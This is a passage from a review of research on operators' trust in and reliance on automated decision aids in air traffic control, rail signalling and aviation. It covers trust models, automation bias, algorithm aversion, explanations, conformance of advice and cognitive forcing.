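For a system that is right 95 per cent of the time, the formula gives a trust level of 0.76 with the illustrative weights and 0.95 with equal ones. If trust ratings could be read as probabilities, a person with the illustrative weights would under-trust the system however much experience they had. Ratings on a questionnaire scale may not be probabilities, so the formula is better for comparing people than for deciding whose trust is calibrated.

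Guo and Yang tested the model on 39 people who each completed 100 trials with four simulated drones. The drones looked for threats with 70, 80 or 90 per cent accuracy, and participants rated their trust after every trial. The model learned each person's weights from the first ten ratings and every tenth rating after that. Its typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for an adapted version of Lee and Moray's 1992 model. It fitted badly for one group whose trust swung far more than the drones' results justified, and for four participants who reported almost no trust throughout. An instructor who expects every trainee to respond to a good record in the same way will misjudge people like these.

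### What the model omits

Trust in the model depends only on the total successes and failures, so a failure on the first day counts as much as one yesterday. That is reasonable if the system never changes, as Guo and Yang assume, but engineers update software and traffic changes. Suppose an operator has seen 200 successes, and an update then makes the system wrong half the time. With the illustrative weights, trust falls to 0.5 only after 80 more cases, 40 of them failures. A real operator should notice the change sooner, and probably would.

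The model also works only when a clear success or failure comes straight after each case. A controller who accepts a recommended heading soon sees whether the aircraft stayed apart, but a dispatcher may never learn whether another route would have been better. Operators who reject advice usually don't find out what would have happened if they had followed it. Someone who loses trust early and stops accepting recommendations therefore stops collecting the evidence that could restore that trust.

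Operators count errors they don't notice as successes. If a system is wrong in 10 per cent of cases and the operator notices half of the errors, it appears to be right 95 per cent of the time. Operators mostly notice errors in cases they could have solved alone, so the system appears most accurate in difficult cases, where they most need to know how accurate it is.

People also hear about systems from each other. *TIP* (2023) extends the Beta model so that a person's totals change when a teammate reports how much they trust a robot. It assumes that teammates report truthfully. A signaller who hears that a new tool went wrong may trust it less without having used it, but the report may be about one odd case.

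Expectations set before the first case also affect trust. Zhang and colleagues describe an experiment with a simulated warehouse in which people were told that an aid was 60, 75 or 90 per cent reliable, although it was 75 per cent reliable for everyone. Those told 60 or 75 per cent later underestimated its reliability, while those told 90 per cent came closer to the true figure. This does not justify exaggerating reliability in training, because in another experiment they cite, people who expected high reliability responded more strongly when performance changed. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, describe an "all-or-none" belief that a system which makes an error is broken. In earlier work, people who held this belief lost more trust after an error.

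### False alarms, misses and easy mistakes

Operators respond differently to false alarms and misses, a distinction the Beta model leaves out. A false alarm is a warning about a danger that doesn't exist, and a miss is a failure to warn about one that does. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* (Drnec, Marathe and colleagues, 2016) reviews experiments in which false alarms made people slower to act on the next alarm, because they checked it first. Misses made people watch the situation more closely when the system was silent. Likewise, if a system recommends action only when it detects a problem, needless recommendations weaken operators' response to later ones, and missed problems make them less confident that no recommendation means no problem.

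False alarms can be common even when a tool is very accurate, because most real dangers are rare. Suppose that 10 in every 1,000 pairs of aircraft are heading for a conflict. A tool detects 9 of the 10 and gives a false alarm for 1 per cent of the remaining 990, which is about 10 pairs. It classifies 98.9 per cent of the pairs correctly, but about half of its alarms are false. When it gives no alarm, it is wrong about once in 980 cases. Controllers can therefore trust the tool too much by following every alarm without question, or too little by disregarding the absence of an alarm, and a single rating of "trust in the tool" cannot express both.

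Designers can reduce missed conflicts by accepting more false alarms. If they make the tool sensitive enough to catch all 10 conflicts but the false-alarm rate rises to 5 per cent, only about one alarm in six is real. Controllers may then respond more slowly to the real ones.

According to studies cited by Zhang and colleagues, mistakes on easy cases reduce trust and use more than mistakes on hard cases, because people notice them more readily. If a tool proposes a platform that is visibly occupied, a dispatcher may reasonably wonder what else it gets wrong. But software and people have difficulty with different tasks. The tool may have missed the occupied platform because one sensor failed, and still be better than the dispatcher at ordering ten trains through a junction. It is sensible to distrust the tool's platform proposals until someone has found the cause, but distrusting everything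 it produces would mean discarding good advice because of an unrelated fault.

### Signallers and automatic route setting

The evidence so far comes mostly from laboratories, where people use a system for an hour or two. *Understanding Is Key* (Balfe, Sharples and Wilson, 2018) studied experienced British signallers who had used one system for at least five years. That system, Automatic Route Setting (ARS), sets routes from the timetable and decides the order of late trains. It acts on its own, so it is not a recommendation system, but signallers can set a route before it does or block it on part of the track. ARS does not show which route it will set next, so a signaller who wants a different order must predict what it will do and step in beforehand.

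Balfe sat beside 21 signallers at eight workstations in four signalling centres, always between 4:30 and 6 pm. Three happened to be on duty twice, which gave 24 observations. Every five seconds, she recorded whether the signaller was watching, intervening, planning, communicating or doing something unrelated. The signallers then rated 19 statements about ARS, covering its reliability, competence, predictability and feedback, as well as their understanding of it and trust in it.

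On average, the signallers spent 48 per cent of the time only watching and 9 per cent intervening. The share spent intervening ranged from 1 to 19 per cent, and signallers at the same workstation differed widely even though they had almost the same trains. One chose not to use ARS at all. All agreed that ARS performed well in normal running but strongly disagreed that it did so during disruption. The others still left it on, apparently treating it as a useful aid with known limits.

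The researchers compared the signallers who intervened least with those who intervened most, relative to others at the same workstation. Signallers who intervened less were more likely to say they understood how ARS worked and why it made its decisions. They also found it more predictable and trusted it more. The two groups did not differ in how they rated its competence, and they differed on only one statement about reliability. Balfe and colleagues conclude that understanding and feedback may matter more than reliability in real safety-critical systems.

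That conclusion needs care because all these signallers had essentially the same system, so its reliability could hardly explain why one intervened more than another. Laboratory experiments, by contrast, vary how reliable the system is. The study is better evidence that, once a system is reliable enough to keep, people who understand it intervene less often. It does not show that a system can make up for being unreliable by being easy to understand.

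The statistical evidence is also weak. The main comparison had 8 signallers in one group and 5 in the other. With 19 statements and three kinds of activity, there were at least 57 tests. About three would reach the usual significance threshold by chance, and nine reached it, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the pattern, but it could explain any one result. General approval of ARS may also have influenced the ratings, because signallers who intervened less were more likely to agree that ARS gives explicit information about its intended actions, which it doesn't.

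The study also did not measure whether the interventions were good. A signaller who understands ARS might intervene less because they know it will handle the situation, or more because they spot problems early. Signallers who found it easy to understand what ARS does also spent more time on unrelated activities. Their understanding may have helped them judge when it was safe to look away, or it may have made them complacent. Researchers would need a record of delays and missed problems to tell which.

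An operator may never understand a neural network as well as these signallers understood ARS, but can still learn where it tends to be wrong.

### Trust based on someone else's tests

A new system has no history with its operators, and the rare cases that matter most may not occur for years. Lee and See note that people trust an engineer they have never met because of how engineers are educated and regulated. Carvell and colleagues propose a comparable basis for trusting air traffic programs. They tested Hawk and Falcon with an adapted version of the examination that NATS gives to trainee controllers.

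The trainees' course lasts five months and includes about 30 practice exercises in fictional airspace. UK regulations specify what the course must cover. In 15 workshops with controllers and instructors, the researchers worked out which of the 39 practical objectives a program could reasonably be tested on. Developers can run the practice exercises as often as they like, but neither they nor the trainees can see the examination exercises in advance, which makes it harder to build a program that handles only the test.

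An instructor watches three half-hour runs, writes a report on each and grades every area of competence on a four-level scale. A separate assessor then reads all three reports and decides whether each area is satisfactory. There is no fixed pass mark. A small isolated error will probably not fail a candidate, but a repeated flaw in technique may. A candidate judged unsatisfactory in any area fails the whole examination.

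The written reports may be more useful to an operator than the grades. In January 2025, the assessor noted three cases in which Hawk did not get aircraft to the level agreed with the next sector. A controller who read that would know, before their first shift with Hawk, to check levels near the sector boundary. The revised Hawk met every agreed level in August, so the controller would also need to know which version was running.

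In the Beta model, a test record sets the starting totals. A controller who accepts a relevant record of 95 correct recommendations in 100 might start at $A = 95$ and $B = 5$. With the illustrative weight of 6, one failure lowers this controller's trust from 0.95 to 0.90, but lowers the trust of someone who starts at $A = B = 2$ from 0.50 to 0.20. A good record can stop an operator from abandoning a sound system after one bad day, but if the test cases were unlike the real ones, the record makes the operator slow to notice a bad system.

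The main difficulty with borrowing a human examination is that examiners can take much about a human trainee for granted, such as the common sense to question an absurd reading. A program might pass the same three exercises and then fail in a way that no trainee would. The researchers also left out communication and "human factors", which includes how a trainee recovers from mistakes. Because instructors look for taught technique, the examination favours conformance, meaning how closely a solution matches the way a controller would have worked. Carvell and colleagues say that Falcon's solutions were less aligned with taught techniques because it tends to produce highly optimised paths rather than orderly, repeatable ones. That could be a weakness, since other controllers must be able to follow the plan, but an examiner could also mark down a good plan for being unfamiliar.

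More tests can reduce the first problem. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026) describes the simulator behind this work, which runs a single sector about 50 times faster than real time. Qualified controllers can also stop a run, question what the program did and replay it, which gives them some experience of their own without risking real aircraft. Carvell and colleagues did not measure whether an examination result changes anyone's trust, but because both programs still fail on safety, the result should lower trust for now.

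### Following wrong advice

An operator who trusts a system may still not act on that trust. Lee and See treat trust as an attitude that is shaped by beliefs. It shapes an intention, which leads to behaviour unless something gets in the way. An operator may intend to use a system but lack the time to switch it on, or intend to check its advice but be interrupted by a telephone call.

Automation bias produces two kinds of error. Operators make an omission error when they fail to act because the system gave no prompt, and a commission error when they follow a wrong prompt. Lee and See cite the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose automated navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for at least a day before running aground.

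Mosier, Skitka and colleagues reported an experiment in 1998 in which 25 airline pilots flew a simulator with automated systems that sometimes failed. The pilots missed about 55 per cent of these failures. Later in the flight, a false message warned of an engine fire while the other engine indications remained normal. Nearly all the pilots who received it shut down the engine. Many later remembered additional signs of fire that had not been there. Pilots' memories are therefore unreliable evidence of whether they checked a warning, and a debriefing that relies on memory may miss the error.

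There was no unaided group to compare these pilots with. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick included one in an experiment published in 1999, in which 80 students watched a set of gauges while doing other tasks. The gauges were always correct. Half the students also had an automated aid that was highly but not perfectly reliable. When the aid failed to announce an event, the students who had it responded only 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for those without it. When the aid's instructions contradicted the gauges, the students who had it followed them in about 65 per cent of cases.

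The figures cover only the cases in which the aid was wrong, so they don't show that the students would have been better off without an aid in every setting. If students respond to every correct prompt and miss 41 per cent of the events that the aid misses, they fall below the unaided rate of 97 per cent only if the aid misses more than about 7 per cent of events. This calculation ignores the harm from wrong prompts. To judge whether its system helps, an organisation needs to know how often the system fails as well as how often its operators fail to notice.

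Workload is part of the explanation. Merritt and colleagues review experiments in which people noticed fewer failures when the automation was highly reliable, but only if they had other tasks to do. Moving attention to manual work can be sensible when the automation rarely fails, so complacency is hard to define without knowing how often an ideal operator would have checked. The signallers in Balfe's study were never away from the workstation for more than about three minutes. They often intervened after leaning back and watching for a while, so a relaxed posture alone did not mean that they had stopped paying attention.

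Skitka's group and others have also studied whether holding people accountable reduces these errors, but accountability cannot help a pilot who mistakenly believes they have checked.

### Abandoning a better algorithm

People can also reject a system that is more accurate than they are. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey called this "algorithm aversion" in 2015. In five experiments, participants chose whether their pay should depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's, often their own. In one task, they used business students' applications to forecast how well the students would do. Participants who had first seen the model's forecasts alongside the true results were less likely to choose the model than those who had not, even if they had also seen it do better than the person.

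No forecast of a student's future is perfect, so participants who saw the forecasting model at work also saw it make errors. They apparently held those errors against the model more than they held human errors against the person. In the Beta model, this would mean a larger $w_f$ for algorithms than for people.

These results can be reconciled with the experiments on automation bias, because the pilot who shuts down a healthy engine does not know at that moment that the warning is false, whereas Dietvorst's participants had seen the true results. A person may follow errors they have not noticed and then abandon the system after noticing one. A training course that only warns against over-reliance could encourage trainees to abandon the system after an error, and one that only presents a good record could encourage them to follow errors they have not noticed. In fault exposure, where trainees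 meet wrong outputs in simulation, the instructor can show each error alongside the system's successes.

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) found a partial remedy. People were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even if only slightly. They also earned more, because the adjusted forecasts were better than the ones they would have made alone. Operators who can alter part of a recommendation might keep using a system that they would otherwise ignore. However, participants in these experiments made one choice about a whole series of forecasts, while a controller decides about each instruction, and a small change to a safe heading can make it unsafe.

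The participants were also not operators. Lee and See cite a study in which pilots, who were used to automation, trusted and relied on it more than students did. Both automation bias and algorithm aversion probably occur among trained operators, but rates measured in students are weak evidence of how often.

### Why a trust questionnaire is a poor test of training

An instructor might judge whether a course has worked by asking trainees how much they trust the system. *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) compared such answers with the behaviour of 17 US Army aviators, who averaged almost 2,200 flight hours. Each completed four five-minute trials of a computer test that combined four tasks: tracking a target, managing resources, handling communications and monitoring systems. They could hand any task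 to automation at any time, and a prompt suggested doing so when their performance dropped. The automation was 70 per cent reliable in two trials and 90 per cent reliable in the other two.

The aviators answered one questionnaire before the trials about how much they generally trust automation, and another after each trial about the automation they had just used. Those who reported more trust in the first also reported more in the second. But neither questionnaire predicted how long they used the automation, whether they switched it on themselves or whether they followed a prompt.

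The task and the workload affected how much aviators used the automation. They switched it on unprompted in 59 of 68 cases for resource management and 51 for tracking, but in only 25 for communications and 24 for system monitoring. They were more likely to follow a prompt when they reported a higher workload. Greater use of the automation was associated with better scores, although it did not make the work feel easier. Whether the automation was 70 or 90 per cent reliable made no detectable difference to how much they used it.

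The study found no link between trust and use, but with only 17 people it could easily have missed a moderate one. For a trait measured once per person, the true correlation would have to be about 0.63 for a study of this size to detect it four times out of five. Five minutes is also a short time to learn how reliable something is. The signallers, who had known ARS for years, did intervene less if they said they trusted it. Stated trust may predict behaviour better when people know a system well and face similar work, as the signallers did, than when the tasks and the pressure keep changing.

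Other evidence is consistent with the Army study. Drnec and colleagues describe people who reported high trust but still chose manual control, and others who reported low trust but used poor automation because they were busy. Lee and See mention an experiment in which people who scored high on a complacency questionnaire detected 53 per cent of the automation's failures, against 19 per cent for those who scored low. An employer using that questionnaire to select vigilant operators would have chosen the group that missed more failures. Merritt and colleagues' newer questionnaire predicted complacency better among 475 people online, with a correlation of −0.42 between attitudes to monitoring and complacency. But they measured complacency by how often people said they would check a system in an imagined situation, so the correlation is between two sets of self-reports.

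Even a questionnaire that predicted use perfectly would not show whether training had worked, because more use is not the aim. Suppose two dispatchers each receive 100 recommendations, of which 90 are right. The first accepts 81 of the right ones and 9 of the wrong ones. The second accepts 86 of the right ones and 2 of the wrong ones. Their overall acceptance rates are 90 and 88 per cent, and they might well report the same trust. But the first accepts right and wrong advice at the same rate, so cannot tell them apart, while the second rejects four out of every five errors. An instructor can see this difference only by counting acceptances of right and wrong advice separately. In daily work, people may not know which advice was wrong until much later, if ever, but in a simulator the instructor can decide it in advance.

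## What explanations and displays do for operators' decisions

A dispatcher who accepts right and wrong advice at the same rate needs information on the screen that helps tell them apart. Designers usually add an explanation of the recommendation. They can also show the software's confidence level, draw the plan alongside the limits it must stay within, or list the evidence for and against several options. Each of these lets the operator check something different, though researchers often call them all "transparency".

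### Four aids at the junction

| Aid | What the dispatcher might see | What the dispatcher can check | What it can leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation of one output | "The express would lose 4 minutes, and its minutes count three times" | Whether the stated reasons fit the facts | Reasons for the other plan |
| Statement of confidence | "88 per cent likely to be the cheaper plan" | Whether this case deserves more time | Errors in data that the software takes as given |
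| Display of the plan and its constraints | Both trains' paths drawn against time, with closed tracks marked | Hard limits, and what happens next | Why the software preferred this plan |
| Evidence for and against several options | The costs and advantages of each order, side by side | Whether the dispatcher's own plan is better | Plans that the software never generated |

The confidence figure can give operators information that the explanation leaves out. The ranking at the junction reverses if the express would lose less than 1 minute 40 seconds behind the regional train. If errors in the 4-minute forecast are normally distributed with a standard error of 2 minutes, there is a 12 per cent chance that the regional train should go first. With a standard error of 1 minute, the chance is only 1 per cent. Only the first case is worth a closer look, but the recommendation and its explanation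 would be identical in both.

Such a figure is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that about 88 of every 100 plans labelled "88 per cent" turn out to be right. Even then, it may not improve decisions. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked people to predict incomes with help from a model. Seeing the model's confidence helped people judge when to trust it, but did not make their final answers more accurate. One likely reason is that they had little information that the model lacked. A dispatcher who has just heard by telephone about a track closure may have such information, and is then better placed to correct the model's plan.

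The effect of explanations and displays also depends on how much time the operator has. Pham, Ali and colleagues argue in *Human-AI Hybrid Paradigm for Collaborative Air Traffic Management Systems* that in urgent work, a view of what the system is doing helps with the decision at hand, while explanations mostly improve the operator's understanding for next time. With more time, both can affect the decision. This is a design argument rather than an experimental result, but air traffic controllers in Toulouse have said much the same about heat maps.

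### How an explanation can sell wrong advice

An explanation gives the reasons for one answer. If the software has the wrong position for a train, it will produce a tidy explanation based on that position, and the dispatcher may find the advice more convincing than the same advice without reasons.

In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) had people judge the tone of reviews and answer law-school admission questions with advice from an AI about as accurate as they were. The advice improved their results, but explanations did not improve them further. People who saw explanations were more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

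Whether that does harm depends on how harmful it is to accept bad advice compared with rejecting good advice. Suppose a system is right in 90 of 100 cases. Without explanations, a dispatcher accepts 85 per cent of the right advice and 40 per cent of the wrong. With explanations, the figures rise to 95 and 60 per cent. Wrong rejections fall from 13.5 to 4.5, while wrong acceptances rise from 4 to 6, so total errors fall from 17.5 to 10.5. But if a wrong acceptance is ten times as harmful as a wrong rejection, total harm rises from 53.5 to 64.5, counting each wrong rejection as 1. A designer who looked only at acceptance or overall accuracy would think the explanations had helped.

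### Heat maps for air traffic controllers

Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct recent test with controllers, reported in *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*. They recruited 21 people at the French civil aviation school in Toulouse. Eleven were experts, mostly instructors, with an average age of 41 and 15 years of operational experience. The other ten were students, with an average age of 22, who were about to join a control centre.

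An optimiser proposed solutions to conflicts between aircraft. It started with many possible sets of flight paths and scored each by the duration of any conflicts, the length of the paths and the number of turns. It then repeatedly varied and recombined sets, mostly those with the best scores. Participants saw the result in two forms. The plain display, which the researchers called "BlackBox", showed the chosen paths, the instructions to give and the smallest distance between the aircraft. The heat map added the paths that the optimiser had explored, with green areas where an aircraft would stay more than 7 nautical miles from the others and red areas where it would not.

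The heat map therefore let a controller ask why an aircraft should turn right rather than left, and how long it could wait before turning. It also needed careful reading, because where a green and a red area overlapped, an aircraft could pass safely only if the other aircraft turned far enough.

Even the plain display showed the plan and its closest distance, so the experiment compared less information with more, not an explanation with nothing. Each participant did a warm-up and one measured scenario with each display, in varying order. They wore a headset that recorded electrical activity in the brain. The workload index was

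$$\frac{\text{theta activity at the front of the head}}{\text{alpha activity at the back}},$$

because theta tends to rise and alpha to fall with mental effort. A second index, the difference in alpha activity between the right and left sides of the forehead, served as a measure of acceptance. Questionnaires covered willingness to use the tool and its expected effect on work.

The workload index was lower with the heat map (p = 0.034), and participants were more willing to use the tool (p = 0.048). The brain measure of acceptance also favored the heat map, but the difference was not statistically significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.070). The heat map had no detectable effect on how much participants thought the tool would improve their work.

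Both positive results are fragile. With four outcomes, a strict correction for multiple tests would require p-values below 0.0125. The workload effect was also small. It accounted for about 1.6 per cent of the total variation in the index, while about 90 per cent came from differences between people unrelated to whether they were experts or students.

Questionnaire answers differed much more clearly by expertise. Students were more willing than experts to use the tool in either form (p = 0.002) and expected it to help their work more (p < 0.001). The experts were also nearly 20 years older, so the cause could be experience, age or both. There was no statistical sign that the heat map affected the two groups differently, but in the interviews the experts ended up favouring the plain display, while students were open to both. Experts worried that heat maps would clutter the radar picture and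 hide important information. Controllers thought the maps better suited to training and planning than to live traffic.

Cartocci and colleagues measured workload and acceptance but not decision quality. They acknowledge that they did not record participants' speed, accuracy or errors in resolving conflicts, so their suggestion that heat maps could lead to fewer errors and faster decisions is a hypothesis. The lower workload could mean that the map made the proposal easier to check, or that participants checked it less. The second possibility is worrying because, according to one remark from the interviews, some controllers, especially students, began to doubt themselves when a proposal differed from their own solution.

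### Controllers who rejected their own solutions

Designers can increase the conformance of advice, meaning how closely it resembles what the operator would have done, instead of explaining unfamiliar advice. To study this, researchers showed controllers their own earlier work without telling them it was theirs.

In the first experiment, part of the MUFASA project, 16 professional controllers resolved conflicts in a simulator. They later saw disguised versions of the same conflicts, with suggested solutions presented as a machine's. According to the Delft magazine Leonardo Times, half of the suggestions replayed the controller's own solution, and half were a colleague's different but workable solution. *Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies* (Westin, Borst and Hilburn, 2013) reports that controllers accepted their own solutions more often, agreed with them more and responded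 to them faster.

But TU Delft's *Studying factors underlying automation acceptance* reports that controllers still rejected 61 of the 256 recommendations, or 23.8 per cent. The researchers suspected that controllers were inconsistent, or disliked advice from any outside source.

*An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, a follow-up by Westin, Borst and Hilburn, tested these ideas with 14 Swedish controllers. The controllers solved the same right-angle conflict four times, with the repeats hidden among other scenarios. Two weeks later, they received advice based either on their own usual solution or on a colleague's. The researchers told them that every suggestion would resolve the conflict, though perhaps not in the best way.

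The nine trainees accepted 14 of the 18 pieces of advice in their own style (77.8 per cent) and 12 of the 18 others (66.7 per cent), a difference that was not statistically significant. The five experienced controllers accepted 19 of 20 suggestions, so their behaviour could not show any effect of conformance. Two participants told Westin and colleagues that they had accepted suggestions they disagreed with. A high acceptance rate in a simulator may partly reflect politeness towards the experimenter, or the assurance that all the advice was safe.

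The experienced controllers also received some suggestions labelled as coming from a human controller and others labelled as coming from automation. The solutions were identical, and the label did not visibly affect acceptance, but participants rated the "human" suggestions as slightly safer and closer to their own way of working. The trainees used two displays of the headings and speeds available to an aircraft. They found the more detailed one more cluttered but better for understanding the advice. They accepted the advice equally often with both, so a display can make people feel they understand advice better without changing whether they accept it.

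Inconsistency remains the most plausible reason for the self-rejections. Suppose a controller turns the first aircraft in three out of four cases and the second in the rest. A replay picked at random would differ from the controller's next solution in 37.5 per cent of cases. The controller would find many of those differences acceptable, so rejecting about a quarter of replays is not surprising.

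The researchers may also have copied the wrong feature of a solution. One controller may always turn the same aircraft, another may always send one particular aircraft behind the other, whichever of the two has to turn, and a third may divide the delay by turning both. Westin and colleagues found four ways to describe this kind of consistency. Every participant was consistent in at least three of the four attempts by one of these descriptions, but could look inconsistent by another. A system that imitates which aircraft someone turns may therefore miss what that person cares about.

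### MAHALO: personal advice with more or less explanation

The later MAHALO project varied conformance and transparency together. In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues tested 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden and analysed the data from 32. Each controller first solved 36 conflicts by hand. Four to six weeks later, they supervised an automated agent that handled routine traffic, and responded to its advice on conflicts.

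The advice came from a model of that controller's own solutions, a model of the whole group's solutions, or an optimiser designed to keep aircraft apart with little deviation from their routes, regardless of the controllers' preferences. The display showed the proposed heading alone, the heading with a diagram of safe and unsafe headings, or the heading with both the diagram and a text giving the system's target separation. Every controller saw all nine combinations in two conflicts, one with aircraft crossing at 68 degrees and the other at 134 degrees.

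MAHALO measured degrees of acceptance rather than a simple yes or no. Controllers could take the advice as given, change the heading slightly, turn the aircraft the other way or change its altitude. Only the Swedish group could reject the advice outright. MAHALO therefore has no single acceptance rate to compare with the earlier 76 or 78 per cent, and its results varied between trials.

| Trial | Separation the optimiser aimed for | How controllers responded |
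|---|---|---|
| Italy, 68° | 6.6 nautical miles | Agreed more with the optimiser than with personal or group advice |
| Italy, 134° | 7.7 nautical miles | More explanation raised agreement with group advice and lowered it for the other two |
| Sweden, 68° | 10.7 nautical miles | Agreed more with personal and optimised advice than with group advice |
| Sweden, 134° | 10.5 nautical miles | Agreed more with personal and group advice than with the optimiser |

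In the first Italian trial, controllers also changed the optimiser's proposed separation by an average of 0.54 nautical miles, compared with 1.62 for advice meant to match their own style. Personal advice clearly beat the optimiser in only one of the four trials, so Westin and colleagues' conclusion that personal advice is more acceptable goes further than these results support.

Two things help explain the muddled results. The personal models were based on only six solutions for each conflict, and most controllers had varied their choices, so the advice may not have reflected each controller's preferences well. The optimiser also behaved differently in the two countries. In Italy, it proposed small turns 20 seconds into the scenario, while in Sweden it waited about a minute and a half or more and aimed for a much wider gap. Controllers who like to act early with a modest margin could reasonably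 accept the Italian solution and dislike the Swedish one.

More transparency did not raise acceptance overall, and if anything, responses became less favourable. This is probably because the text showed controllers the system's target separation, so they could see when it differed from their own preference. In the second Italian trial, with the fullest display, controllers whose usual margins were close to the optimiser's typically left its separation unchanged, while the others typically changed it by about 2.6 nautical miles.

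That is a success if the purpose of a display is to support an informed choice. Westin and colleagues themselves argue that designers should aim for understanding rather than agreement. Controllers seem to want understanding too. CORDIS's *Finding automation's place within air traffic control systems*, a European Commission account of the project, reports that they were open to the system but less keen to act on its outputs without inspecting them first. But neither MUFASA nor MAHALO measured how often controllers caught advice that would have failed, so they provide evidence about preferences, not error detection.

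### What familiar advice costs

Zou, Lyu and Borst (2026) write in *Solution space path planning* that many tools have been developed for air traffic controllers but few have reached real operations, because controllers did not accept them. Advice that is familiar to controllers might help, but it can lose the benefit the optimiser was supposed to add.

Acceptance alone is a poor target because advice that operators reject more often can still save more delay. Suppose operators accept 78 per cent of advice in their own style and 67 per cent of an optimiser's, roughly the trainees' rates, which come from very few decisions. If an accepted plan in the familiar style saves 4 minutes of delay and an accepted optimiser's plan saves 6, the average savings are about 3.1 and 4.0 minutes per recommendation. The familiar advice saves more delay on average only if the optimiser's accepted plans save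 less than about 17 per cent more than accepted plans in the familiar style.

At the extreme, a system that proposes exactly what the operator would have done can save time and effort but cannot improve the decision. It also removes the check that an independent system would provide. With the accuracies used earlier, when a dispatcher and an independent system agree, they are wrong about 6 times in 1,000. If the system copies the dispatcher, who is right 90 per cent of the time, they are wrong 100 times in 1,000, but the dispatcher may feel just as reassured. Westin and colleagues acknowledge that conformance can reproduce human errors and that highly personal solutions may be hard for the next controller to understand at a handover.

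They propose, as a compromise, starting with familiar advice and gradually moving towards better solutions as operators gain trust. This could keep a tool in use during its first months, but operators would need to know that the system was changing. Otherwise, they would learn to trust one kind of advice and then receive another.

It may be better for an AI planner to follow the profession's standards than one person's habits. The planner that Zou and colleagues describe builds in principles that controllers share, such as keeping aircraft safely apart and choosing practical routes, then searches for near-optimal paths. The MAHALO results suggest adding a small personal adjustment by letting each controller set the preferred separation within safe limits while the optimiser works out the rest. A controller who prefers 8 nautical miles would no longer have to correct every proposal that aims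 for 6.

### Making the operator think first

Another approach is to change when the advice appears. Cognitive forcing means designing a system so that people have to think before they can follow its advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this with 199 people who had to replace an ingredient in a meal to cut its carbohydrates. Some had to choose an answer before seeing the AI's. Others had to ask for the advice or wait for it. Comparison groups saw the advice and an explanation straight away.

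People in the forcing conditions followed wrong advice less often than people who got explanations immediately, though they still followed some of it. The designs that reduced this error most were the ones people liked least. These designs helped most among people who said they enjoy effortful thinking, so an employer could not expect the same benefit from every operator.

A dispatcher who chooses before seeing the software's advice also keeps the two opinions independent, which makes a later disagreement informative. But this takes time. If the dispatcher has two minutes and needs 50 seconds to form a plan, 70 seconds remain for comparing it with the software's. A controller with 15 seconds may not have time for both. An organisation could therefore require a first answer for flow plans and platform changes but not for urgent headings. It would also have to prevent people from entering a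 careless first answer just to reveal the advice.

Researchers have explored a less intrusive way to do this for pilots deciding where to divert. In *Building Trust by Supporting Situation Awareness*, Storath, Zhang and colleagues (2022) discussed two mock-ups with professional pilots, using the case of a passenger who has a heart attack. One mock-up ranked airports by criteria the pilot had set. The other listed nearby airports in a table, with flight time, runway length, weather and distance to a hospital, and flagged values that needed attention without recommending an airport. When the pilot entered the medical emergency, the flags changed. Heavy traffic became less important because the pilot could declare an emergency and get priority, while the table now showed a warning for an unreliable helicopter service.

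The pilots seemed to prefer the table with flags. They also rejected the idea of judging during an emergency how far to trust the software, and wanted its trustworthiness guaranteed beforehand. They saw a diversion as a process that began well before the final choice, when they started building a picture of the weather and the available airports. These were preliminary reactions to mock-ups, so they do not show that either design leads to better diversions.

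Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) compared recommendations with this kind of continuous support in *Beyond Recommendations*, a study of 32 professional pilots in realistic scenarios. Continuous support helped pilots reason from the situation to a choice and consider matters that the system did not cover. Pilots decided faster when they had both continuous support and recommendations, but a recommendation could also interrupt their reasoning. Thinking first therefore doesn't have to take longer overall if the software helps people gather information before they need to decide.

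Evaluative AI, which Tim Miller proposed in 2023, gives no recommendation. The person considers possible answers, and the software supplies evidence for and against each one. At the junction, a dispatcher could ask about sending the regional train first. The display might show what each train would gain or lose, and how wrong the forecast for the express would have to be for this plan to be better. The dispatcher would learn which forecast to question, which a recommendation alone would not show.

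*A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues) describes GridOptions as the first AI-based decision-support tool deployed at a company that runs a high-voltage power grid. When lines are at risk of overload, control-room engineers can choose among many ways to relieve them, and these differ in their effects. GridOptions searches for options that are good by several measures and aren't just variations of the same plan.

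Leyli-abadi and colleagues' rationale for this design is that it draws on the engineers' expertise and mitigates both over-reliance and under-reliance. Its use in a control room shows that it is practical, but not that it leads to better decisions. Some experimental support comes from *Towards the New XAI* (2024), in which Le, Miller and colleagues found that people who received evidence for and against possible answers made more accurate decisions and relied less on the AI than people who received recommendations. They also rejected slightly more good advice. The task was estimating house prices, without the time pressure of train operations. Reading evidence on several plans takes longer than reading one plan, so this method suits decisions with minutes or hours to spare.

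### People and software together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination performed 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of people or AI alone, but 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone.

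When people alone outperformed the AI, combining the two raised performance above that of either, but when the AI was better, adding people lowered performance below the AI's own level. This may be because people who are better at a task are also better at recognising wrong advice. Neither explanations nor statements of confidence made a detectable difference. A smaller 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues had also found no benefit from explanations beyond that of the advice itself.

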